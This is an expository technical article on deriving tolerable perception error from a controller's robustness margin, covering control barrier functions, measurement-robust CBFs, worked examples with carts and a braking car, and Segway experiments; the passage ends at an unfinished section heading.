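# Deriving tolerable perception error from the robustness margin of a controller

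## Safe control from an estimated state

A feedback controller steers a machine by repeatedly taking in measurements, computing a command and applying it. Control engineers call the machine the plant, and the numbers that describe its present condition, such as position and speed, its state. Proofs that a controller keeps a plant out of danger usually assume that the controller has the exact state. This is rarely true of real machines, as Rober, Jia and How (2026) point out in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*. The controller instead works from a state estimate, which in many robots and cars a neural network computes from camera images or laser scans. The estimate always contains some error. A controller that satisfies its safety condition with some margin can stay safe despite a limited amount of error, and control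 theory has tools for computing how much. This tolerable error then serves as a requirement on the network.

### The loop and its notation

In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) drove a Segway, a two-wheeled self-balancing platform, towards a wall of yellow boxes at 1 m/s and required its position to stay below 2 m. The Segway is the plant. Its state consists of position, forward speed, pitch angle and pitch rate, and its input is the torque at the wheels. A perception map estimates position from the reading of an onboard camera. Here the map is the camera's own localisation software, though a trained network could be used instead. Wheel encoders and an inertial sensor provide the other three values accurately enough that the researchers could focus on position errors. The controller computes a torque from the estimated state 250 times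 a second.

In symbols, the plant obeys

x' = f(x) + g(x)u

where x is the state (the whole list of numbers), x' is its rate of change and u is the input. The term f(x), called the drift, is the motion that happens with no input at all, and g(x) describes how strongly the input acts on each part of the state. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, write both out for a car that follows another car. The state consists of the car's own speed v, the lead car's speed w and the distance D between them. With no force at the wheels, drag slows the car, the lead car speeds up or slows down as its driver likes, and D changes at the rate w − v. Those three rates make up f. The input is the wheel force, and g divides it by the car's mass and applies it to v alone.

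The sensor's reading is y = p(x), where p stands for everything that lies between the physical state and the sensor's output. The perception map, written q̂, turns the reading into the state estimate

x̂ = q̂(y) = x + e(x)

and e(x) is the perception error. This notation comes from Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*. Their model makes two simplifications. The same state always produces the same reading, so there is no random noise, and a single reading contains enough information to recover the state, which would fail for a speed and a single photograph. Weather and light are also missing from p(x). Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, put them back: they study a simulated car that gets its lane position and its distance to the car ahead from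 two networks, LaneNet and Yolo, and they let the estimate depend on the environment as well as on the state, because fog changes the picture while the car stays where it is.

### Safe sets and barrier functions

Safety means that the state never leaves a chosen region, the safe set, which contains the states x with h(x) ≥ 0 for a chosen function h. For the Segway, h is 2 minus the position, which is the distance left before the line. For the car, Ames and colleagues use h = D − 1.8v, where D is the distance in metres and v is the speed in metres per second. This follows the driver's rule of keeping "half the speedometer" as distance. A system is safe under a given controller if every trajectory that starts in the safe set stays in it, and the set is then called forward invariant.

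When does that happen? Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the answer to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. Provided h has a nonzero slope at the edge, the set is forward invariant if and only if h' ≥ 0 at every point of the edge, where h = 0. As a recipe for a controller this is awkward, since it asks for nothing until the edge and then for everything at once. Demanding h' ≥ 0 everywhere would be too strict in the other direction: the Segway could never move towards the boxes at all. The condition for a control barrier function (CBF) lies between the two:

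L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The first two terms add up to h', the rate at which h changes as the system moves. L_f h is the slope of h multiplied by f, and it is the part due to the drift. L_g h is the slope of h multiplied by g, so L_g h(x)u is the part that the input controls. The function α is any strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as α(r) = r. Moving α(h) to the other side gives h' ≥ −α(h), which means that h may fall no faster than α(h), which shrinks to zero as h does.

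For example, a Segway can be simplified to a cart with position x whose speed is the input u, so that x' = u. If h = 2 − x and α(r) = r, then L_f h = 0 and L_g h = −1, and the condition becomes u ≤ 2 − x. The cart may then move toward the line x = 2 at up to 1 m/s when it is one metre away, and at up to 0.1 m/s when it is ten centimetres away.

If h' ≥ −h, then h(t) is at least h(0) times e^(−t), so a cart that starts with h > 0 stays safe. For a general α, the condition reduces to Nagumo's at the edge of the safe set, because α(0) = 0. Outside the safe set, α(h) is negative, so the condition forces h to rise, and a system pushed out by a disturbance comes back. The condition also isn't very restrictive. In the 2019 overview, Ames and colleagues report that if the safe set is closed and bounded, and some controller can keep the system inside it, then h satisfies the condition for some choice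 of α.

A function h is a CBF if at every state some input satisfies the condition. Where L_g h = 0, the input has no influence on h', so the drift alone has to satisfy the condition. Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s, 40 m behind a car doing 15 m/s, and let α(r) = r/2. Then h = 40 − 36 = 4, and the car must brake at 1.7 m/s² or harder. With a gap of 50 m it could still speed up, by at most 1.1 m/s². When Ames and colleagues simulated this h, the controller exceeded the usual comfort limits on acceleration and braking, so they derived more complicated barrier functions that exclude the states from which permitted braking would come too late. The method also has to be modified for the real Segway, because torque affects its position only through its speed, so L_g h = 0 for h = 2 − x. Cosner and colleagues therefore predict where a backup controller that balances the Segway upright would take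 it over the next second, and impose the condition on the predicted states.

Many inputs may satisfy the condition, and a designer usually has a preferred one in mind, such as the torque that follows a driver's speed command. Call it k_d(x). A safety filter changes it as little as possible:

choose the u that minimises ½‖u − k_d(x)‖²
subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

This is a quadratic program, a problem with a squared cost and constraints that are linear in the unknown u. With a single constraint and no limits on the input, it has an explicit solution. For the cart, the filter outputs the smaller of the driver's speed and 2 − x.

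### What happens when the filter uses the estimate

The filter's formulas use the true state x, but the controller only has the estimate x̂. Suppose the cart's camera reads 0.4 m short, so that x̂ = x − 0.4. The filter then enforces u ≤ 2 − x̂, which is u ≤ 2.4 − x. If the driver asks for 1 m/s from x = 0, the cart runs at full speed to 1.4 m and then slows down smoothly, but it starts slowing 40 cm too late. It crosses the line at 2 m after about 2.3 seconds and keeps moving towards 2.4 m. The estimate approaches 2 m but never reaches it, so the run would look safe in a log of the controller's own variables.

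Cosner and colleagues found the same thing with the full Segway. In simulation, with the same constant error of 0.4 m, the true position left the safe set after 3 seconds. On the physical machine, with the camera's actual errors, it left after 6.7 seconds. The estimated position stayed safe in both runs. Dean and colleagues simulated a Segway that had to keep its pitch angle within limits. An ordinary CBF filter violated the limits when the measured angle was off by 0.2. It violated them again when a model trained on 800 labelled camera images supplied the estimate, although the error in that run never exceeded 0.183. In experiments by Rober and colleagues, drift in the position estimate of a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot led a standard CBF filter to steer it into an obstacle.

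Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, treat an error in the state estimate as an error in the input, because the plant receives the command that is correct for the estimate x̂ rather than for the true state. For the cart, that command is up to 0.4 m/s too fast.

Lipschitz constants measure how steeply the terms of the safety condition change with the state, and therefore how much harm a given error can do. A function φ has Lipschitz constant L on a region if |φ(a) − φ(b)| ≤ L‖a − b‖ for all a and b in it. For example, φ(x) = x² has L = 2 between −1 and 1, because its slope there never exceeds 2 in size. An estimate within 0.1 of the true x then gives a square within 0.2 of the true square. At x = 1 and x̂ = 0.9, the squares differ by 0.19. Between −10 and 10 the constant is 20, and the same error of 0.1 can shift the square by almost 2. For the cart, the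 left-hand side of the safety condition is 2 − x − u, which has constant 1 in x, so a position error of 0.4 m shifts it by at most 0.4.

These constants are harder to derive from a formula for complicated plants. Dean and colleagues estimated theirs by taking the largest slope between neighbouring points on a grid. This method can miss a steeper stretch between two grid points, so the estimate can be too low, and any guarantee that relies on it may not hold.

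### Two premises

The cart's filter is easy to fix if the position estimate is never off by more than 0.4 m in either direction. The filter can subtract this bound and enforce u ≤ 2 − x̂ − 0.4. Since x̂ is at least x − 0.4, the right-hand side is at most 2 − x, so the true condition holds for any error within the bound. The measurement-robust CBF of Dean and colleagues generalises this subtraction. However, even when the estimate is perfect, the cart now stops 40 cm short of where it could have stopped safely.

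The argument that the repaired cart is safe has two premises:

- **Controller premise:** the controller keeps the system safe under every perception error up to a bound.
- **Perception premise:** the network's error stays within that bound at every state the system reaches.

The system is safe if both the controller premise and the perception premise hold, but the two need very different evidence. The controller premise concerns equations that an engineer wrote down, so a proof can settle it to the extent that those equations describe the plant. The perception premise depends on a trained network and the images it will receive in operation.

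Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2026) state the controller premise exactly in *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty*. Let B be the set of all states that the true state might be, given an estimate x̂. The safe set is forward invariant if the true state always lies in B and a Lipschitz continuous controller always picks an input that satisfies the CBF condition at every safe state in B. When B is large, some of these states may require opposite inputs, and then no single input satisfies the condition at all of them.

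The perception premise bounds the error at "every state the system reaches", which looks circular because the states the system reaches depend on the errors. Requiring the bound on the whole safe set removes this circularity. A trajectory that starts in the safe set has a bounded error at the start, so the controller premise keeps it in the safe set, where the error remains bounded.

Splitting the argument this way mainly gives the engineer a specification for the network. Requiring it to "perceive correctly" would fail every network if taken literally, since every numerical estimate is slightly wrong, and a looser reading leaves it unclear which networks pass. Miao and colleagues regard the lack of specifications for learned components as the reason safety analysis of such systems is hard, and note that ordinary software engineering depends on specifications for unit tests and modular design.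 The cart's controller supplies a specification that q̂(p(x)) must lie within 0.4 m of x for every position x in the safe set, under all the conditions in which the cart will operate. An engineer can test this at a given position by comparing the network's estimate with a tape measurement, and a single error of 0.5 m shows that the network fails. The 0.4 m bound comes from the controller's slack, so the people who train the network don't need to know anything about barrier functions. The specification also allows errors that the controller can tolerate, so a network that reads 0.3 m short everywhere meets it.

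Dean and colleagues observe that analyses of learned models tend to bound the average error, while safety needs a stricter bound on the error at each point. A network that is off by 5 cm on average may be off by a metre at the one position where the cart should be braking.

A real network may not satisfy such a requirement. Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, warn that on inputs unlike the training data the true error can far exceed the assumed bound, in which case the safety guarantee no longer holds. Miao and colleagues call the two premises a perception contract and state them in terms of sets of permitted estimates. They use data on a network's errors to work out which true states could have produced each estimate, and the controller then acts on the riskiest of them. Of 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios that had ended in a safety violation, this correction made 33 safe. They attribute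 the other 12 to the perception premise, because the sets learned from data did not always contain the true state.

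## What counts as a tolerable perception error

The repaired cart can take at most 0.4 m of error: an estimate 0.5 m short would carry it 10 cm over the line. To state this for any system, fix a plant, a safe set and a controller k. The controller tolerates an error bound ε if

- for every starting state x(0) with h(x(0)) ≥ 0, and
- for every error signal e(t) with ‖e(t)‖ ≤ ε at all times,
- the loop x' = f(x) + g(x)k(x + e(t)) keeps h(x(t)) ≥ 0 at every time t ≥ 0.

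The tolerable error is the largest such ε. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) use almost the same condition in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. They check it up to a fixed time horizon and require it to hold for every disturbance, which covers wind, slippery ground and mistakes in the plant's equations.

The second "every" is the hardest to test. It covers whole error signals, so the error may change from moment to moment in whatever way does the most harm. For a taxiing aircraft, Lin and colleagues find that the worst error at each moment lies at one end of its permitted range, and that the aircraft's state determines which end. Random errors rarely follow such a pattern. In a second case study, of a rover steering around obstacles, Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each starting state on a grid.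 The simulations failed to identify many starting states from which a collision was possible.

### A braking budget

Suppose a car that can brake at 6 m/s² approaches a stationary obstacle. From speed v it needs v²/12 metres to stop, which is 33.3 m at 20 m/s. The safe set contains the states in which the true distance to the obstacle is at least v²/12. The controller brakes fully whenever the estimated distance is at most 5 m more than the stopping distance for the estimated speed. With perfect estimates the car stops 5 m short of the obstacle, and this 5 m is the robustness margin.

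Now let the speed estimate read 20 m/s while the car is really doing 20.5 m/s. The true stopping distance is 20.5²/12 = 35.02 m, so the speed error has used 1.69 m of the buffer. That leaves 3.31 m for distance error. If the distance estimate is too long by exactly this much, braking starts 35.02 m from the obstacle and the car stops just as it touches. Other splits are possible at the same speed reading:

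| Speed underestimated by | Buffer used | Left for distance error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0 m | 5.00 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 1.69 m | 3.31 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 3.42 m | 1.58 m |
| 1.4 m/s | 4.83 m | 0.17 m |

When a controller uses two estimated quantities, the tolerable error is a set of pairs, each with one error per quantity, rather than a single maximum. The designer has to choose one pair, presumably giving more of the robustness margin to the quantity that is harder to estimate from an image.

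The choice also depends on the car's speed range. At a reading of 30 m/s, the same speed error of 0.5 m/s uses 2.52 m of the margin and leaves 2.48 m for distance error. At 10 m/s it leaves 4.15 m. If the network must meet one pair of error limits at all speeds up to 30 m/s, the distance limit has to be 2.48 m to cover every starting state, although the network could safely be less accurate at low speed.

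Processing delay uses up part of the same buffer. If the network takes 0.1 s to turn an image into an estimate, a car at 20.5 m/s has moved 2.05 m closer by the time the estimate arrives. This has the same effect as overestimating the distance by 2.05 m, and it leaves 1.26 m for the network's own error. A delay of 0.16 s would leave nothing. A larger network that is more accurate but slower can therefore make the car less safe. Lin and colleagues study a rover with a similar problem. It navigates by camera, and in the dark its position error may grow by 0.1 m per second in each direction until it switches on its headlights. They compute how long the rover can safely drive unlit from each state, and have it switch the lights on when that time runs out.

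Weak brakes also reduce the buffer. If they deliver 5.5 m/s² instead of 6, a car at 20.5 m/s needs 38.2 m to stop, and the buffer shrinks from 3.31 m to 0.13 m.

### Network bounds, test averages and pixel radii

An engineer can compute the tolerable error from the plant and the controller before anyone trains a network. A perception system's actual error bound is a separate quantity, and the perception premise requires it to be no larger than the tolerable error.

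The network's bound may hold only in part of the state space. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) assumes a perception map whose error stays below a known limit as long as the measured part of the state stays within a given region. The controller design then adds a constraint that keeps the measured part in that region despite errors up to the limit. If no controller can tolerate errors as large as the network's bound, the network has to improve. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) automates this with an algorithm that trains a controller and a barrier function together. If the algorithm fails to find a pair that works, it collects more data on the perception module's errors and tries again.

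A low average test error does not ensure that every error stays within the tolerable limit. Dean and colleagues chose the settings of their Segway's image model to minimise its average error on held-out images. They then ran a filter designed for errors of up to 0.2, and the largest error in that run was 0.201. The Segway stayed safe, which is unsurprising because such a tiny excess matters only if it comes at a bad moment, but the safety proof no longer covered that run.

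Some guarantees are statistical. In *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) model the perception of a car that follows another as the truth plus Gaussian noise, a bounded bias and occasional missed detections. Gaussian noise can take any value, so no finite ε covers every error. They therefore prove that the expected squared deviation from the desired gap and speed stays bounded. This bound is useful for judging how well a car follows, but it doesn't rule out an occasional collision.

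The radius used in work on adversarial robustness is even less like a tolerable perception error. It is the largest change to an image's pixels under which a network's output stays the same, or nearly so. It is measured in brightness, whereas the braking car's tolerable error is in metres. It also limits only how far the output moves from the network's estimate for the original image, and that estimate may be wrong. A network that outputs "50 m" for every image has an unlimited pixel radius and would drive the car into the obstacle. Conversely, a change of light can alter every pixel by more than the radius while the estimate remains accurate. A pixel result helps only when combined with a bound on the error for the unaltered image. If that error is at most 2 m and the permitted pixel changes move the output by at most 1 m, the total error is at most 3 m, which is within the car's limit of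 3.31 m.

### Fixed and informed controllers

The definition assumes a fixed controller. A designer who knows the error bound can often change the controller to tolerate more error, so the error a given controller can tolerate is often less than what a suitable controller could.

Lin and colleagues mostly address the first. Their aircraft taxies at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline. A network estimates its sideways offset and heading from a wing camera, and the controller steers according to a weighted sum of the two. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on simulated runway images, took bounds wide enough to contain a given share of those errors, and computed whether the worst errors within the bounds could push the aircraft off the runway within 20 seconds. The aircraft was safe with bounds that contained up to 99.68% of the test errors, but not with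 bounds that contained 99.7%. With the same aircraft and network, other choices of the two weights kept it safe at 99.7%. Too much weight on the offset made the aircraft overcorrect when it misjudged its position, and too much weight on the heading let it drift off course while its estimates showed it as aligned. Even the 99.68% bounds leave out about one test error in 300, so the result doesn't establish the perception premise for this network.

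Both questions have exact answers for the pool heater in Kobayashi, Salay and colleagues (2021), *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty*. The heater must bring the water to between 30 and 40 °C, and its original specification allows any temperature change that, added to the thermometer reading, gives a result in that range. This specification tolerates no thermometer error, because it allows heating right up to the limit. If the thermometer can be off by 3 °C, for example, it may read 29 °C when the water is at 32 °C. The heater can then add 11 degrees and bring the water to 43 °C.

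Kobayashi and colleagues then automatically redesign a variant of the heater for a known error bound. In this variant, an energy-saving rule limits the heater to changing the water temperature by at most 4 degrees if the water is already within limits. A redesign that keeps this rule tolerates 2 °C of error. Suppose the error is at most Δ and the reading is 30 − Δ. The water may then be at 30, where the rule allows at most 4 degrees of heating, or at 30 − 2Δ, where it needs at least 2Δ degrees. One action suits both cases only if 2Δ ≤ 4. Without the rule, the heater tolerates 5 °C of error by always aiming for a reading of 35. No redesign can tolerate more, because the permitted range is only 10 degrees wide.

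A wall has only one dangerous side, so safety sets no limit on the tolerable error. Given a known error bound δ, the cart's controller can subtract δ as before and allow a forward speed of at most 2 − x̂ − δ, or zero if that is negative. Zero is always safe, because a cart that hasn't crossed the line won't cross it by standing still. This works for any finite δ, but a larger δ makes the cart stop further away, up to 2δ short of the line when the estimate is too far forward by the full δ. If the cart has to unload within half a metre of the line, the task limits δ to 0.25 m.

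Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026) give the general condition. If the system has a single input of unlimited size and L_g h never changes sign in the safe set, some value of that input is safe for all the possible true states at once, however many there are. For the cart, L_g h = −1 everywhere, so driving slower is always safer.

Their counterexample is the system x' = x + u, which drifts away from zero without input and must stay between −1 and 1. The input must be −1 or lower at x = 1, and 1 or higher at x = −1. With an error bound of 1, an estimate of zero means the true state could be at either end, and no input works for both. The barrier condition with h = 1 − x² and α(r) = r fails at a smaller error bound. At an estimate of zero with error bound d, it requires u ≤ (1 − 3d²)/(2d) if the true state is d, and u ≥ −(1 − 3d²)/(2d) if it is −d. Since either is possible, u must satisfy both,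 which it can do only if d² ≤ 1/3, or d is at most about 0.58.

An informed controller may also need to plan ahead. In another example from the same paper, the state must stay outside an ellipse, and the estimate of each of its two coordinates may be off by up to 0.5. A controller that picked a safe input whenever one existed still drifted to estimates for which no safe input existed. Nanayakkara and colleagues solve this with a second barrier that confines the state to a region where L_g h stays positive. The system then remains safe under any bounded error, but it can no longer use the rest of the original safe set.

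As a middle course, the designer can add caution without knowing the bound. Nanayakkara and colleagues show in their 2025 paper that a suitable extra term in the safety condition preserves the original safe set under small errors and a somewhat larger set under bigger ones. For the cart, this means subtracting a fixed margin, say 0.3 m. The cart then stays behind the line for errors up to 0.3 m, and an error of 0.4 m takes it at most 10 cm over. The designer still needs the bound to work out which guarantee applies.

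### One-sided errors

The definition above limits the size of the error but ignores its direction, which matters a great deal for the braking car. Overestimating the distance by 4 m while underestimating the speed by 0.5 m/s causes a collision. Underestimating the distance by 6 m makes the car stop about 11 m from the obstacle instead of 5 m, which wastes time and may annoy the driver behind. A requirement of the form "distance error at most 3.31 m in either direction" would reject a network that underestimates the distance by 6 m in fog, even though that network never endangers the car in this example.

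For safety, it is enough that the distance estimate is at most 3.31 m too long and the speed estimate at most 0.5 m/s too low. These limits are stricter than necessary because errors can offset each other. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the speed estimate is 20.5 m/s, the controller starts braking 1.69 m earlier, so the distance estimate can be up to 6.69 m too long.

The definition can use this freedom if its condition ‖e(t)‖ ≤ ε becomes "e(t) lies in E", where E is any set of errors, symmetric or not. Analyses often start with such a general set but later reduce it to a bound on the size of the error. Dean and colleagues start from an arbitrary bounded set of errors for each sensor reading, but their safety theorem uses only the length of the longest error in the set, so a 6 m error in the harmless direction counts as much as a 6 m error in the dangerous direction. The uncertainty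 sets in the 2026 paper by Nanayakkara and colleagues need not be symmetric around the estimate, so their condition preserves the difference between directions.

The benefit of a one-sided requirement depends on the safe set. The pool has a limit at each end, so a thermometer that reads too high is as bad as one that reads too low. The runway has two edges, and the harmful direction changes with the aircraft's position and heading. Even for the car, errors in both directions are dangerous once another car follows closely behind, because braking too early can then also cause a collision.

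## Barrier functions that allow for measurement error

The repaired cart subtracts its error bound of 0.4 m from the distance left before the line. This is enough because an error in the position estimate shifts the left-hand side of the safety condition by the same amount. In most plants, the relationship is less simple because the drift and the effect of the input both change with the state. Dean and colleagues extend the subtraction to such plants with the measurement-robust control barrier function (MR-CBF).

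### One input for every possible state

Let c(x, u) stand for the left-hand side of the CBF condition:

c(x, u) = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x))

Safety requires c(x, u) ≥ 0 at the true state x, but the controller has only the reading y and the estimate x̂. If the error lies in a known set E(y), the true state is x̂ − e for some e in E(y). Let X(y) be the set of these candidates. Dean and colleagues begin with the exact requirement:

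for every reading y that can occur in the safe set, some input u gives c(x, u) ≥ 0 for all x in X(y)

The first cart's condition gets stricter as x grows, so only the candidate nearest the line matters. In other plants the worst candidate may lie anywhere in X(y) and may move when u changes, so a filter would have to search the whole set for every input it considers. Dean and colleagues avoid the search with a stricter condition that needs only the estimate:

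c(x̂, u) − ε(L_Lfh + L_αh + L_Lgh‖u‖) ≥ 0

Here ε is the size of the largest error in E(y), and L_Lfh, L_αh and L_Lgh are the Lipschitz constants of L_f h, α(h) and L_g h. ε may differ between readings, so it can be larger for a blurred image than for a sharp one. h is an MR-CBF if, for every reading and estimate that can arise in the safe set, some input satisfies this condition with strict inequality.

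For the first cart, L_f h and L_g h are constant and α(h) has Lipschitz constant 1, so the condition becomes 2 − x̂ − u − ε ≥ 0, which is the same rule as before.

In another example, a cart must stay within 2 m of a charging post at x = 0, again with x' = u. Let h = 4 − x² and α(r) = r. Then L_f h = 0, L_g h = −2x has Lipschitz constant 2, and α(h) = 4 − x² has Lipschitz constant 4 on the safe set. Suppose the estimate is x̂ = 1 and ε = 0.1. An ordinary filter, which treats the estimate as the true position, lets the cart move away from the post at up to 1.5 m/s. The exact requirement allows 1.27 m/s, which is the limit for a cart at 1.1 m. For outward speeds, the MR-CBF condition is 3 − 2u − 0.1(4 + 2u) ≥ 0. It allows 1.18 m/s, slightly less than the exact requirement, but the filter doesn't have to search over the possible positions.

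### The proof

The argument compares c at the true state with c at the estimate. Whatever the input,

c(x, u) ≥ c(x̂, u) − |c(x̂, u) − c(x, u)|

The difference on the right has three parts, one for each term of c, and a Lipschitz constant limits each of them:

- the drift term changes by at most L_Lfh‖x̂ − x‖;
- the term α(h) changes by at most L_αh‖x̂ − x‖;
- the input term changes by at most L_Lgh‖x̂ − x‖‖u‖, because the change in L_g h multiplies u.

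Since ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε, the whole difference is at most ε(L_Lfh + L_αh + L_Lgh‖u‖). The MR-CBF condition subtracts exactly this amount, so an input that satisfies the condition at x̂ gives c(x, u) ≥ 0 at the true state. If the controller is also locally Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output has a Lipschitz constant near every point, the ordinary CBF theorem implies that a system that starts in the safe set stays there.

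This proves the controller premise for the bound ε. The argument doesn't depend on where the bound comes from, so it applies equally to measurements from a neural network, a laser scanner or a tape measure.

### Large inputs and the cone program

The factor ‖u‖ appears because an error in the state estimate also causes an error in the predicted effect of the input. The larger the input, the more harm this error can do.

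In an extreme case, the cart is near its charging post, with an estimated position of 0.05 m and ε still 0.1. The true position may be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.15 m, so the cart could be on either side of the post. An ordinary filter treats the cart as being on the positive side and permits any speed in the negative direction. The MR-CBF filter limits the speed to about 36 m/s in the negative direction and 12 m/s in the positive direction. No real cart reaches these speeds, but the same pattern occurs in plants where the limits matter.

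Dean and colleagues work out when a larger input helps satisfy the condition. With the input pointing in the best direction, each unit of its size adds ‖L_g h(x̂)‖ to the left-hand side and subtracts εL_Lgh. If the first term is larger, a large enough input always satisfies the condition. Otherwise the best input is zero, and the plant's drift alone has to keep it safe. This makes an MR-CBF harder to find than an ordinary CBF. Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that some systems have a CBF but no MR-CBF, and Rober and colleagues add that the search gets harder as the error grows.

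The factor also changes the kind of problem the filter has to solve. The ordinary filter's quadratic program cannot contain ‖u‖, which is not linear in u. Collect the terms without u into a number r, so that the condition reads

L_g h(x̂)u + r ≥ εL_Lgh‖u‖

This constraint has the form q₀ ≥ ‖q₁‖, for a number q₀ and a vector q₁. The pairs (q₀, q₁) that satisfy it form a second-order cone, which is an ordinary three-dimensional cone when q₁ is two-dimensional. Minimising a linear objective under such constraints is a second-order cone program. The filter's objective is quadratic, so Dean and colleagues introduce an extra variable t, minimise t − k_d(x̂)·u, and require ‖u‖² ≤ 2t, which is another cone constraint.

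Cone programs are convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a local optimum that isn't global. Standard software solves them quickly enough for a control loop. Sometimes the filter does not need a cone program. With a single input, ‖u‖ is |u|, and the condition splits into two linear ones. If L_g h is constant, as for the first cart, the factor disappears.

### Assumptions about images, noise and constants

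The proof uses only the bound ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε, not the assumption that each reading determines the state. Without that assumption, however, ε cannot be small. If a corridor looks identical at two places 3 m apart, a network that estimates position from one image at a time must give the same estimate at both, so it will be at least 1.5 m off at one of them no matter how much it is trained.

The model of Dean and colleagues excludes random error. If such error stays within ε, the inequality still holds at each instant. However, the theorem also requires an input that varies continuously with the state, and a noisy camera can produce different inputs at the same state. Dean and colleagues leave both noise and estimators that combine several readings over time to later work.

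The theorem also assumes continuous time, while the camera in the simulation delivered 15 images a second. A machine moving at 1 m/s travels almost 7 cm between images, so ε has to cover that distance as well as the network's error.

The theorem assumes that the Lipschitz constants hold on the safe set, but the filter evaluates its terms at the estimate, which can fall outside that set when the true state is near the edge. Two of the terms can then be dangerous, but the third, α(h), makes the filter more cautious because it is negative at the estimate and at least zero at the true state.

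Suppose the floor is level up to the first cart's line at 2 m and slopes upwards beyond it, so that a cart past the line rolls back at 5 m/s for each metre of overshoot. The drift is zero everywhere on the safe set, so L_Lfh = 0 there. If the cart is exactly on the line but the camera reads 2.3 m, the filter includes a backward drift of 1.5 m/s in its calculation that does not exist. It therefore allows the cart to drive forward over the line at up to 0.8 m/s, even though the measurement error is within the bound of 0.4 m.

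Computing the constants on the safe set enlarged by ε fixes this. In this example, L_Lfh becomes 5, and the filter moves the cart back at 1.2 m/s or faster. Cosner and colleagues define their constants over the entire state space, which also works if such constants exist, but for h = 4 − x² they do not, because the slope of x² grows without limit. Cosner and colleagues found some of their constants by sampling states in simulation, which can miss a steep region, as a grid can.

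The theorem provides no guarantee for a system that starts outside the safe set or whose error exceeds ε. Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated a one-dimensional system whose state should stay between −1 and 1, and started it at 1.3. With a constant error above a certain size, the state grew without limit under the MR-CBF controller.

### What a slack variable does to the guarantee

If no input satisfies the condition, the cone program has no solution and the controller has no command to send. Dean and colleagues therefore describe a relaxed version, common in practice, that always has a solution. It introduces a slack variable s, requires only that the left-hand side stay above −s, and adds a penalty of ps² to the objective, where p is a large number.

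With slack s, the guarantee weakens to h' ≥ −α(h) − s. If s is bounded, the system stays in a set somewhat larger than the original one. But the bound is not known in advance, because s grows as large as necessary wherever the original condition cannot be met.

A quadratic penalty also produces some slack when none is necessary, because a very small s incurs almost no penalty and brings the input closer to the one the driver wants. Suppose the first cart's driver keeps asking for 1 m/s. The cart can then stop up to 5 mm past the line with p = 100 and up to half a metre past it with p = 1, whereas the unrelaxed filter would have held it at the line. An engineer who uses slack should therefore choose p according to the permitted overshoot, or move the line back by that amount.

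The slack still has a mathematical justification. The safety theorem requires a locally Lipschitz controller, and Dean and colleagues prove that the relaxed filter is one, provided ε is never zero. They leave the question open for the strict filter. Because the relaxed filter may violate the condition that the strict filter enforces, neither filter is proven to meet both requirements. I expect this gap to matter less in practice than a wrong ε, but a complete safety argument has to close it.

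### Backup sets and limited actuators

The filter described so far can choose an input of any size, but real motors and brakes have limits. A condition that requires more than they can deliver is of no use. Backup sets address these limits by ensuring that the machine always has a safe manoeuvre left.

For the braking car, the backup controller is full braking at 6 m/s², and the backup set contains the states in which the car is stopped and clear of the obstacle. From any other state, the designer can simulate full braking for a fixed time T. If the simulated car stays clear throughout and reaches the backup set by time T, the starting state belongs to an expanded set. For a long enough T, this set contains exactly the states in which the obstacle is at least v²/12 metres away.

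A car in the expanded set can always stay there by braking, so every state in the set has a safe input within the limits. The car can drive freely until it has to brake to stay in the set. A short T makes the set smaller than necessary. With T = 2 s, the set excludes every speed above 12 m/s, even on an empty road, because the car could not stop within 2 s.

To turn this into barrier conditions, let φ_τ(x) be the state that the backup controller would reach from x after τ seconds. The filter requires the CBF condition to hold for h(φ_τ(x)) at every τ from 0 to T, and for h_B(φ_T(x)), where h_B defines the backup set. This also solves the problem that torque has no immediate effect on the Segway's position, because torque applied now changes the predicted positions.

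A computer can check only finitely many values of τ, so Cosner and colleagues subtract a further margin to cover the gaps. This margin is half the time between checks, multiplied by the Lipschitz constant of h and by the fastest rate at which the state can change under the backup controller. For a car with a top speed of 20 m/s and checks every 0.1 s, the margin is about 1 m.

They then add the MR-CBF margin to each of these conditions, using Lipschitz constants for the predicted quantities. The proof applies the same argument as before to each condition. But the added margins can be so large that even the backup controller fails to satisfy the conditions, so the filter may find no input even when a safe manoeuvre exists. Cosner and colleagues assume that a suitable input exists, suggest adding slack when it does not, and leave the question to future work.

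### The Segway test

The researchers put this filter on their Segway and drove it towards the yellow boxes as before, at 1 m/s with the limit at 2 m. To set the error bound, they compared the camera's estimates with those of a motion-capture system, which they treated as the truth, and chose 0.4 m as an upper bound for all readings. In the outdoor runs they used the wheel encoders as the truth instead, because these had closely matched the motion capture over short distances. The onboard computer solved a cone program with five unknowns, four linear constraints and six cone constraints 250 times a second. The torque was limited to 20 Nm in either direction.

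The true position left the safe set at 6.7 seconds with the ordinary backup filter, but both the true and estimated positions stayed inside with the measurement-robust filter.

This was the first experimental demonstration of MR-CBFs, and it shows that a small onboard computer can run the cone program fast enough to balance and stop a real machine. It is weaker evidence about the error bound, because the 0.4 m came from recorded runs and the error could exceed it if the camera loses track of its surroundings. The reported comparison also covers only one scenario, in which the dangerous direction is always the same.

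### Input limits together with an observer

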